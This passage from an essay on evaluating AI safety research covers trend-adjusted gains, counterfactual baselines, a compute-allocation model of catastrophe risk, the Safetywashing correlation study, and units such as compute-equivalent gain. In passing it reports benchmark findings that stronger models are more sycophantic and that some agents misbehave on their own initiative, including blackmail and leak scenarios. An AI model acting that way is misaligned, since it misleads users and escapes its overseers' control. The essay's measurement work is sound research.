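Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives reasons to expect disagreement even about the signs. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles, though apparently defensive, would have made a nuclear first strike more likely, because the country behind it would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while other people count geoengineering among the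 defences against climate change. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call such cases obvious but give opposite answers. He also wonders whether people's classifications simply follow whatever danger is getting attention, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is superintelligence now. If so, a value of *h* chosen today may not last, and his advice to have different people regularly re-evaluate each line of work applies to *h* as well.

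A version of the net form appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). It defines a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, so that

change in gap = change in AI capability − change in control.

This is the net form with *v* and *h* both equal to one and the sign reversed, so a lower number is better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that setting both weights to one is legitimate only if the two scales are fixed and use the same unit. It also notes that the equation follows from the definition of the gap and is not evidence that the gap is widening. The same is true of every formula in this section.

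### Subtracting the trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika plot anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy, measuring detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gets 50 percent and a perfect detector gets 100.

Ordinary classifiers lie along a rough line, on which AUROC rises with accuracy. If we extend that line to perfect accuracy, it reaches an AUROC of only about 88 percent. On that trend, even a classifier that never mislabelled an ImageNet photograph would rank a random anomaly below a random normal image about 12 percent of the time. Getting further requires methods that lift a classifier above the line. (A straight line needn't hold that far out, so 88 percent is a rough guide to the limit.)

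The trend-adjusted gain measures how far a method lifts a model above the line:

trend-adjusted gain = Δ*S* − *b* × Δ*C*,

where *b* is the slope, the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Suppose the slope is 0.5, a figure invented for the example. A new detection method adds 4 points of accuracy and 6 of AUROC. The trend predicts 0.5 × 4 = 2 of those 6 points, which leaves a gain of 4. A better-trained classifier adds 10 points of accuracy and 5 of AUROC. The trend predicts all 5, so nothing is left. In a paper that reported only AUROC, gains of 6 and 5 would look much alike.

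This explains what Hendrycks and Mazeika mean when they ask for more safety than there would have been by default. They label one method on the plot a capabilities method and comment that it makes the model no safer than it would be by default. A researcher could have called that method safety work in good faith, because it did raise the safety score.

The formula has the same form as the net measure, with *b* in place of *h*, but the two numbers mean different things. The slope *b* describes what usually happens when models become more capable, and researchers can estimate it from data, whereas the harm *h* is a judgement about what capability does to the world. Someone who sets *h* at 2 would give the new detection method a net value of 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, even though its trend-adjusted gain is 4.

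Trend adjustment can also give a good score to a project with a very large capabilities externality. A method that added 40 points of accuracy and 24 of AUROC would have a trend-adjusted gain of 24 − 20 = 4, the same as the new detection method, which added 4 points of accuracy. A supporter of the strict rule would therefore consider trend adjustment useless on its own. It shows that the safety gain is more than a by-product of capability, but the capability gain must still be judged separately.

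#### Where the slope comes from

This all depends on the slope, which can be hard to estimate. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's actual circumstances, scores models on both capability and avoiding harm. Going from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Going from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and harm avoidance by 0.11. Dividing the change in harm avoidance by the change in capability gives slopes of about −0.13 and 0.18.

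Suppose a method adds 0.5 to capability and 0.05 to the harm score. Its trend-adjusted gain is 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04 with the Gemini slope and 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 with the Claude slope. Whether the method falls short of the trend or comfortably beats it therefore depends on the family of models chosen for comparison. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a slope that describes many models belongs with the study of correlations across models. But a researcher who has only a few models to compare may face much the same problem.

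When the slope is negative, meaning safety normally falls as models improve, a method that keeps safety steady while capability rises counts as progress because its trend-adjusted gain is positive. That seems right, since the method has prevented a decline, but users of the new model would be no safer by the safety measure than they were before.

Researchers already use the same reasoning on finished models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, ranks models by safety and adjusts the ranks for capability. Considerable differences between developers remained after the adjustment, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57 (out of a maximum of 1) for the two safety measures. Models of similar capability can therefore differ a good deal in safety, and part of the difference is associated with the company that built them. This gives some hope that safety can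 be improved separately, though a comparison of finished models can't identify which of a company's projects made the difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, claims more specifically that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability scaling would predict.

### What would have happened without the project

Each formula includes a change, so it needs a baseline. Using the situation before the project began as that baseline credits the project with everything that happened in the meantime.

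The field in the earlier example has 20 units of safety and 80 of capability when a project starts. A year later it has 24 and 90, an increase of 4 units of safety and 10 of capability. If the field would have reached 22 and 88 without the project, the project added only 2 units of each. Its safety-to-capability ratio is 0.4 when measured against the starting totals, but 1 when measured against what would have happened without it. With *v* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, its net value is −1 by the first comparison and +1 by the second, so the choice of baseline determines whether the project was a mistake.

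A project's ratio and the net form both require this estimate for safety and for capability. So does the field's ratio, which should compare the field with the project to the field without it at the same date. Experiments can provide part of the estimate. A team can train two copies of a model, one with its method and one without, and compare them. This shows what the method does to a model, but it doesn't show whether another team would have found the same method three months later, or whether publication led others to build on it. Christiano and his critic disagreed about RLHF for this reason, since they were arguing about what would have happened if it had not been developed when it was.

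The trend-adjusted gain requires an estimate of how safe an ordinary model would be at the same level of capability, which is easier to get because it can be based on existing models. The gain doesn't account for whether the capability would have arrived anyway, because the formula subtracts only the safety that came with that capability. The estimate also goes out of date. If every developer adopts a method that works well, the next generation of ordinary models will include it and the trend line will move up. A new model that uses the method will then show no trend-adjusted gain, even though the method still makes it safer.

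### A formal model of the trade-off

Some recent work derives the effect of capability on risk from a model of AI development instead of choosing *h* directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan describes moving compute between safety and capability as a quantitative form of differential technological development.

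Both kinds of research affect the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of the danger builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. If *D* is the danger in a given month without any safety knowledge, and *K* is the stock of safety knowledge, the remaining danger is

*D* × *e*^(−*K*).

Safety research raises *K*, and capability research raises *D*. Adding about 0.69 to *K* halves the danger in every later month. The effects of both kinds of research are measured in the same unit, the probability of catastrophe.

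Gan's baseline is a "full speed" policy, under which the company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. At full speed, the company gets from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts in 18 months. Gan compares every other policy with the dates on which each level of capability would have arrived at full speed. Halving the share for capability research delays the end point by 4.1 months, because the company's compute has grown by the time it reaches the later stages. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

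In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent at customers' expense lowers it to about 58 percent without delaying any capability. Doing more of the safety work early, at the same cost to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. Both changes improve safety and leave capability unchanged, like the step from model A to model B.

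Slowing capability research has two opposing effects in this model. Safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability, but people are exposed to the danger at each level for longer. In the main scenario the extra time matters more, and moving a small amount of compute to safety cuts 25 percent more danger if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, taking the compute from capability research cuts less danger than taking it from customers. The sign of *h* in the net form therefore depends on how productive safety research is, so two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about whether slowing down helps.

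Gan also considers safety research that advances capability, a capabilities externality. A regulator has to fix the shares of compute in advance, subject to limits on delay and on what customers lose, without knowing how safety research works. The regulator therefore picks the shares that minimize the largest possible loss compared with an informed choice. In one version of this problem, that loss is 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capability would eliminate the loss, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Safety work that speeds up development causes less delay and smaller losses for customers, so an informed regulator could allocate more compute to it. The externality helps here because the regulator has promised to limit delay, so someone who would welcome delay has no reason to count it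 as a benefit.

The percentages rest on judgement. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40 percent, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. This uncertainty matters for a regulator who promises both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. To keep both promises, safety researchers would have to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57 within 30 months, which is impossible under any policy if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

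## Testing whether safety benchmarks track general capability

The slope used to calculate a trend-adjusted gain can change sign when a researcher compares two Claude models instead of two Gemini models. A larger sample of models gives a more reliable estimate of the trend and lets researchers test whether a safety benchmark measures anything apart from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested several dozen benchmarks this way in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the term "safetywashing" for both deliberate and unintentional cases.

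### How the test works

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of abilities such as commonsense, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Chat models are fine-tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions. All 26 had openly available weights and came from model families current in early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The team separately analyzed 27 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned in this way.

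The scores form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is its value on that first component:

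capability score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂,

where the *b*s are the model's rescaled scores and the *w*s are the weights. The component accounts for 70.8 percent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models, so one number captures most of the differences between models. Among chat models it runs from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step compares this ranking of models with their ranking on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose five models, listed from least to most capable, score 31, 30, 32, 34 and 33 for safety. Their capability ranks are 1 to 5 and their safety ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four models are out of place by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with *n* = 5 models

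ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Ren and colleagues would write this as 80 percent, which means that the two rankings are very similar. It doesn't mean that capability makes up 80 percent of the safety score. On this scale, 100 percent is the same order, −100 percent is the reverse order, and zero is no relationship.

As an example of a high correlation, the paper notes that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. Pairs of the paper's own capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 percent on average. The paper treats any correlation below 40 percent as low, which is a convention.

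Using 67.5 percent as the yardstick slightly overstates how much safety benchmarks resemble capability tests. That figure comes from comparing single benchmarks with each other, whereas the study compares each safety benchmark with a less noisy composite of 12 benchmarks. The capability benchmarks correlate with that composite at 83 percent on average, ranging from 61.5 percent for the mathematics problems in MATH to 89.7 percent for the medical questions in MedQA. These correlations are high partly because each benchmark is part of the composite, so a fair yardstick is probably between 67.5 and 83 percent.

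### Results for chat models

The team reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated each benchmark's scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
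| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Jailbreak resistance | HarmBench, three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

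Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlate highly with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, is much like an ordinary capability benchmark. This is unsurprising, since the grading is meant to match human preferences and people prefer competent answers.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and researchers have used it to test steering as well as whole models. The 81.2 percent correlation is for a multiple-choice version. When chat models write their own answers, the correlation is 32.8 percent if a grader checks only for truth, and 72.9 percent if the answer must also be informative. A model that replies "I have no comment" to everything scores well on truth alone but badly when answers must also be informative. The correlation can therefore be above or below the 40 percent line, depending on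 how researchers score the answers.

The oversight result is open to a different objection. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for the supervisors to check. GPQA is a set of science questions made difficult so that researchers could run experiments in which a person tries to get true answers from a model that knows more than they do. When models simply take the test themselves, their scores measure how much they know, so a high correlation with general capability is little evidence about whether an oversight technique works. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate oversight from capability, and that much of the research called scalable oversight has turned into ways of improving scores in mathematics and question answering.

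Robustness benchmarks vary widely in how closely they track capability. ANLI, a fixed set of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, correlates with capability at 81.5 percent. ImageNet-A, a similar collection of difficult photographs, correlates with ordinary ImageNet accuracy at 97.9 percent. But when an algorithm searches for a small change that will fool the particular image classifier being tested, the correlation is −41.8 percent. Better models can now handle most of the fixed examples, but an attacker who adapts to each model can still find new ones that fool it.

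Ren and colleagues use this to argue against choosing safety problems by verbal reasoning. One can argue that robustness is separate from intelligence, because resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer, or that they are the same, because driverless cars would be far more useful if unusual situations didn't confuse them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither would have let a researcher predict that ANLI and adaptive attacks differ so much in how they track general capability.

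### Negative correlations

A negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe. The −66.8 percent correlation for sycophancy means the stronger chat models tended to repeat the answer the user seemed to prefer more often. Training a bigger model of the same kind would probably not improve that score.

The weapons figures are negative because of how WMDP is scored. The benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the safety score goes down as accuracy goes up. More capable models usually have more of this knowledge, so a strongly negative correlation is expected. WMDP is useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, and Ren and colleagues don't count it as prone to safetywashing.

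But it is open to the opposite abuse. A model that knows no biology gets an excellent biosecurity score, so a developer could look safe by releasing an incompetent model. Jailbreak tests share this weakness to some extent. Among base models, resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlates with capability at −79.2 percent, compared with −31.4 percent among chat models. This is probably because base models have had little or no training in refusing requests, so they fail to produce harmful instructions mainly because they don't know how. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines this problem in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general capability correlated at 0.906 with one measure of behaviour but at only 0.239 with a conditional safety score.

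Negative correlations may matter more as people use models as agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports that several offer preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more on their own initiative or are easier to attack.

### Two perfectly calibrated models

Calibration is the clearest example in the study because the reason for the correlation can be worked out by hand. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

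Suppose a model always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*. A right answer costs (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one costs *c*², so the average is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, called refinement, doesn't involve confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 percent.

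| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The first two models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a much better score. The third model is badly underconfident, yet it still scores better than the perfectly calibrated model that is 60 percent accurate. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" after making a model more accurate, even if its confidence became less trustworthy.

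The alternative is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term alone. On this measure the first two models tie at zero and the other two tie at 0.3. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlates with accuracy on the same questions at 95.5 percent, while RMS calibration error correlates at 20.1 percent. The figures for image classifiers are 98.5 and 15.2 percent. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, RMS calibration error correlates with accuracy at 47.9 percent, which is above the team's own threshold for a low correlation.

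The Brier score can be misleading when used to compare different models, but it is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model. If a team adjusts the overconfident model in the last row to report 60 percent confidence, its score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. All of that improvement comes from calibration because accuracy hasn't changed.

### How safetywashing arises, and how to prevent it

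Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. First, people count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, though with other authors and a different framing it would pass for ordinary capabilities work. Second, companies have a public relations motive, because stronger models usually score better on several safety benchmarks and companies can advertise those scores, especially when regulators or the public are paying attention. Third, researchers who want grants have a reason to describe capabilities work in terms of safety. These explanations are plausible, but correlations between benchmark scores can't test people's motives.

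As an example of misuse, they cite BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One part asks ambiguous questions, and the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A second part, which serves as a comparison, supplies the missing information. Scores on this second part correlate with capability at 76.8 percent, but Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

"Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that benchmark designers look for safety properties that don't improve with capability. It also recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only if they have made differential progress, and that they recheck the correlations as training methods change.

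Ren and colleagues prefer safety measures with a built-in control for general capability, such as RMS calibration error. Researchers could instead keep the correlated benchmarks and agree to compare methods only on the same underlying model, but Ren and colleagues think such norms are too weak. Early research on image corruption, for example, used measures that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later work drifted back to measures that didn't. Once a score becomes popular, people will raise it in the easiest way, which is to build a better model.

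The study also gives advice on choosing research problems. It draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that exploit growing compute tend to overtake methods that make the best of a fixed amount. If a safety problem shrinks as models grow, capabilities researchers will deal with it anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain.

### From a benchmark to a project

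TruthfulQA's 81 percent correlation with general capability describes how scores lined up across 26 models, not how much of a project evaluated on TruthfulQA is capabilities work. Someone might fine-tune one model to stop repeating misconceptions and raise its TruthfulQA score by ten points while its capability scores stay the same. The project would have no measurable capabilities externality, and the benchmark's correlation would still be about 81 percent. A high correlation does justify suspicion of anyone who reports a higher TruthfulQA score for a new model and nothing else.

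A safety benchmark that correlates with general capability can still measure something important. A model that invents drug doses is dangerous even if larger models do it less. Ren and colleagues would leave the problem to capabilities researchers, which is sensible if those researchers will solve it soon and completely enough. A correlation doesn't show that they will, and the anomaly-detection trend that Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted stopped well short of a perfect score.

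A safety benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability can still be worthless. If researchers assigned safety scores by tossing coins, the scores would have close to zero correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality.

R-Judge is a less artificial example. In this benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. One possible score is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that specificity hardly tracks capability across 20 models, correlating at 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. But a model that calls every record harmless gets perfect specificity. The same model would score only 50 percent on balanced accuracy, which averages the results for harmless and unsafe records. Balanced accuracy correlates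 with MMLU at 0.71, so a researcher who followed only the advice to prefer decorrelated measures would pick specificity, the worse measure.

The advice from Ren and colleagues also contains some tension. They would like safety researchers to find training methods that make safety improve automatically with scale. If someone found such a method for jailbreak resistance and every developer adopted it, jailbreak benchmarks would begin to correlate with capability. Anyone who saw only the new correlation might dismiss the benchmarks as capability tests, even though successful safety work produced the correlation. They would say that researchers should then move on to another problem, which is fair, but a high correlation still doesn't show whether a benchmark was ever about safety.

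### Objections from readers

A companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, drew several objections, which the team discussed in the comments. One reader asked why the analysis relied on correlation when the slope seems more relevant. In the example of five models, the safety scores ranged from 30 to 34, and the correlation would still be 0.8 if every gap between them were ten times as large. If a large increase in capability changes a safety score by only a point or two, nobody can advertise the change as a breakthrough, however well the rankings agree. A co-author largely accepted this, saying that the team had used correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks and agreeing that low variation in scores would usually make a benchmark harder to use for safetywashing.

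A more serious objection is that the correlations reflect the history of AI development. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation for weapons knowledge would weaken and might become positive. The reader added that a researcher could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training in the sample.

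The author who replied agreed that the correlations aren't causal and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist. They also thought the method works best among models built in similar ways. *Safety, or Just Capability?* supports that caution. It found that correlations between capability and safety among models from the same company varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreak resistance.

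Principal component analysis gives more weight than a simple average to the capability benchmarks that distinguish models best, but the author said an average would probably produce much the same results.

The study's sample is also small, a problem the readers didn't raise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 68 percent, using a standard approximation. For MT-Bench's 78.7 percent, the interval is about 58 to 90 percent. These intervals are too narrow because the approximation treats the models as independent, and 8 of the 26 are versions of Qwen 1.5. The study can therefore distinguish MT-Bench from the jailbreak tests with some confidence, but it can't reliably show which side of the 40 percent line a nearby benchmark falls on.

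### Newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, come closest to an independent check. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and set aside eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable scores. They tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models more similarly than benchmarks that claim to measure different things. They didn't calculate a single capability score.

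Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. They also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions from pairs of benchmarks, first assuming that both benchmarks measure one ability and then that each measures a separate one. When they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, adding the second ability improved the AUROC of the predictions by only 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The broad findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

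The relationship between bias scores and capability looks worse in the newer study than it did in 2024, when Ren and colleagues found mostly low correlations. This is partly due to the choice of tests. In one of the newer study's benchmarks, models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from their race, gender, age and education, and are penalised for differences between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore do worse, and scores do correlate negatively with knowledge.

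Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models alike. Format predicted this similarity about twice as strongly as subject did. Since most jailbreak tests use free answers and many capability tests use multiple choice, some of the difference in how they rank models may come from format rather than safety. Format can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses free answers graded by a language model, yet it correlates strongly with capability.

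Other recent work gives reasons to be careful with any single figure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that three separate abilities described the results better than one, so it may not make sense to ask whether "safety" as a whole tracks capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 with 20 models. Two other changes were small enough to be chance. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40, and its correlation with jailbreak resistance went from 0.08 to 0.34 when the sample grew to 41.

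Ren and colleagues left out transparency (the area that includes interpretability), anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. The seven safety areas that Desai and colleagues studied don't include interpretability either. To find out whether interpretability results track general capability, researchers would have to apply the same interpretability method to many models and check whether it works better on the more capable ones.

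## Finding common units for safety and capability

A rank correlation depends only on the order of models' scores, so Ren and colleagues never had to decide how large a safety gain was. Ratios and the net form depend on the sizes of gains, which require units. To rank projects by ratio, a funder needs to measure every project on the same safety scale and the same capability scale. To judge whether a project is worth doing at all, she also needs an exchange rate, the amount of safety that makes up for one unit of capability, which is *h*/*v* in the net form. Similarly, a company that earns dollars and pays its staff in yen needs an exchange rate to know whether it made a profit, even if it knows both amounts exactly.

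There are several candidate units. Some work tolerably well for capability, but safety is much harder to put on a scale.

### Benchmark points and standard deviations

The simplest unit is a benchmark point, usually one percentage point of accuracy. A common alternative is the standard deviation, which measures how widely models' scores spread around their average. Dividing a gain by the standard deviation shows how large the gain is compared with the usual differences between models.

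The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose two teams test methods P and Q, each on its own pair of benchmarks, with these invented results:

| | Method P | Method Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety gain in points | 10 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the safety benchmark | 20 | 4 |
| Safety gain in standard deviations | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capability gain in points | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the capability benchmark | 2 | 10 |
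| Capability gain in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ratio in points | 10 | 3 |
| Ratio in standard deviations | 1 | 7.5 |

P's safety-to-capability ratio is more than three times Q's when measured in points, but Q's is more than seven times P's when measured in standard deviations. P's ten-point safety gain is less impressive than it looks because models' scores vary widely on the safety benchmark, while scores on its capability benchmark vary so little that even a one-point gain is more worrying than it seems.

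The order reverses only because the teams used different benchmarks. If both had used the same pair, converting to standard deviations would have multiplied both ratios by the same number without changing their order. But the conversion could still change whether a method appears to have improved safety more than capability. For example, P's safety gain was ten times its capability gain in points, but no larger in standard deviations.

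Standard deviations also depend on which models a researcher includes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a list of language models with capability scores. The scores run from about 54, for a small model from 2023, to 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Among models released in 2026, they run only from 142 to 162. A researcher who includes the older models gets a much larger standard deviation, so the same capability gain looks much smaller. On a benchmark where every model scores nearly the same, a gain of half a point can amount to several standard deviations even if nobody using the model would notice it.

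### Training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements that researchers had measured on different benchmarks. They converted each one into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

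1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the new method.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so tool use helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1 percent as much compute as its original training.

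A gain of 1 means no improvement, and the gains from methods that don't interfere with each other multiply. If two methods each have a gain of 2, using both gives a gain of 4. Counting gains in doublings therefore makes sense, with no improvement counting as zero.

Measuring capability gains in equivalent training compute makes very different methods comparable, but a gain on one benchmark needn't be a general gain. Extra training compute usually improves performance on most tasks, so a method that matches its effect on one benchmark usually improves capabilities less overall. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. Anyone who wants a single number for the capabilities externality of RLHF has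 to decide how to average these estimates.

The unit also captures effects that testing the model alone would miss. Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 26 for a verifier that rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the best. The verifier does roughly what the probe did in the earlier coding example, where the developer discarded flagged programs and had the model try again.

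The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds, taken from cases where a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. The gain can also vary with model size. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more.

#### Compute as a unit of safety

The same arithmetic works for safety. A researcher could ask how much extra compute would have raised a safety score by as much as her method did. If the answer were 8 times as much, and the method's capability gain were equivalent to 2 times as much, the safety gain would equal three doublings of compute and the capability gain one, a ratio of three. A ratio of one would mean that the method raised safety only as much as ordinary scaling would have for the same capability gain. This ratio is the trend-adjusted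 gain in different units.

But this unit works only for safety scores that improve with compute. Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness scores did, while sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks tended to get worse. If larger models are more sycophantic, no amount of compute will match a method that reduces sycophancy, so step 3 has no answer. The unit fails for the problems that scaling won't solve, which are the ones Ren and colleagues most want safety researchers to work on.

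### Index points and days of progress

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The principal component that Ren and colleagues used has a similar purpose, but they needed scores for the same 12 benchmarks from every model.

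The formula shows that benchmark points are a poor unit, because the same general improvement can add very different numbers of points. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score by 20 points on WeirdML (from 39 to 59 percent) and by 47 points on ARC-AGI (from 25 to 72 percent). Going from 160 to 170 would add only about 4 points on ARC-AGI, because the score would already be close to 100 percent.

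Index points become easier to interpret as time. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Suppose a safety method also raises a model's index by 0.28 points. For a model that gets about half of ARC-AGI right, that corresponds to roughly one and a half percentage points on that benchmark. At 14 points a year,

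0.28 / 14 = 0.02 years,

or about 7 days of frontier progress. "Seven days" means more to most people than "0.28 points", and it allows comparison with guesses such as Christiano's that his early work brought powerful AI a few days closer.

The conversion depends on the pace of the field. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 0.28 points would be 17 days. Compute converts to time in a similar way. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 across the board would be worth about 19 days of software progress.

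A gain as small as 0.28 points is hard to measure. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty on either side is more than ten times that gain and equals about 12 weeks of progress. A team could measure the gain much more precisely by testing the same model with and without its method on the same questions, because many of the errors would affect both versions equally, but it would still need a lot of questions.

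#### From one model to the frontier

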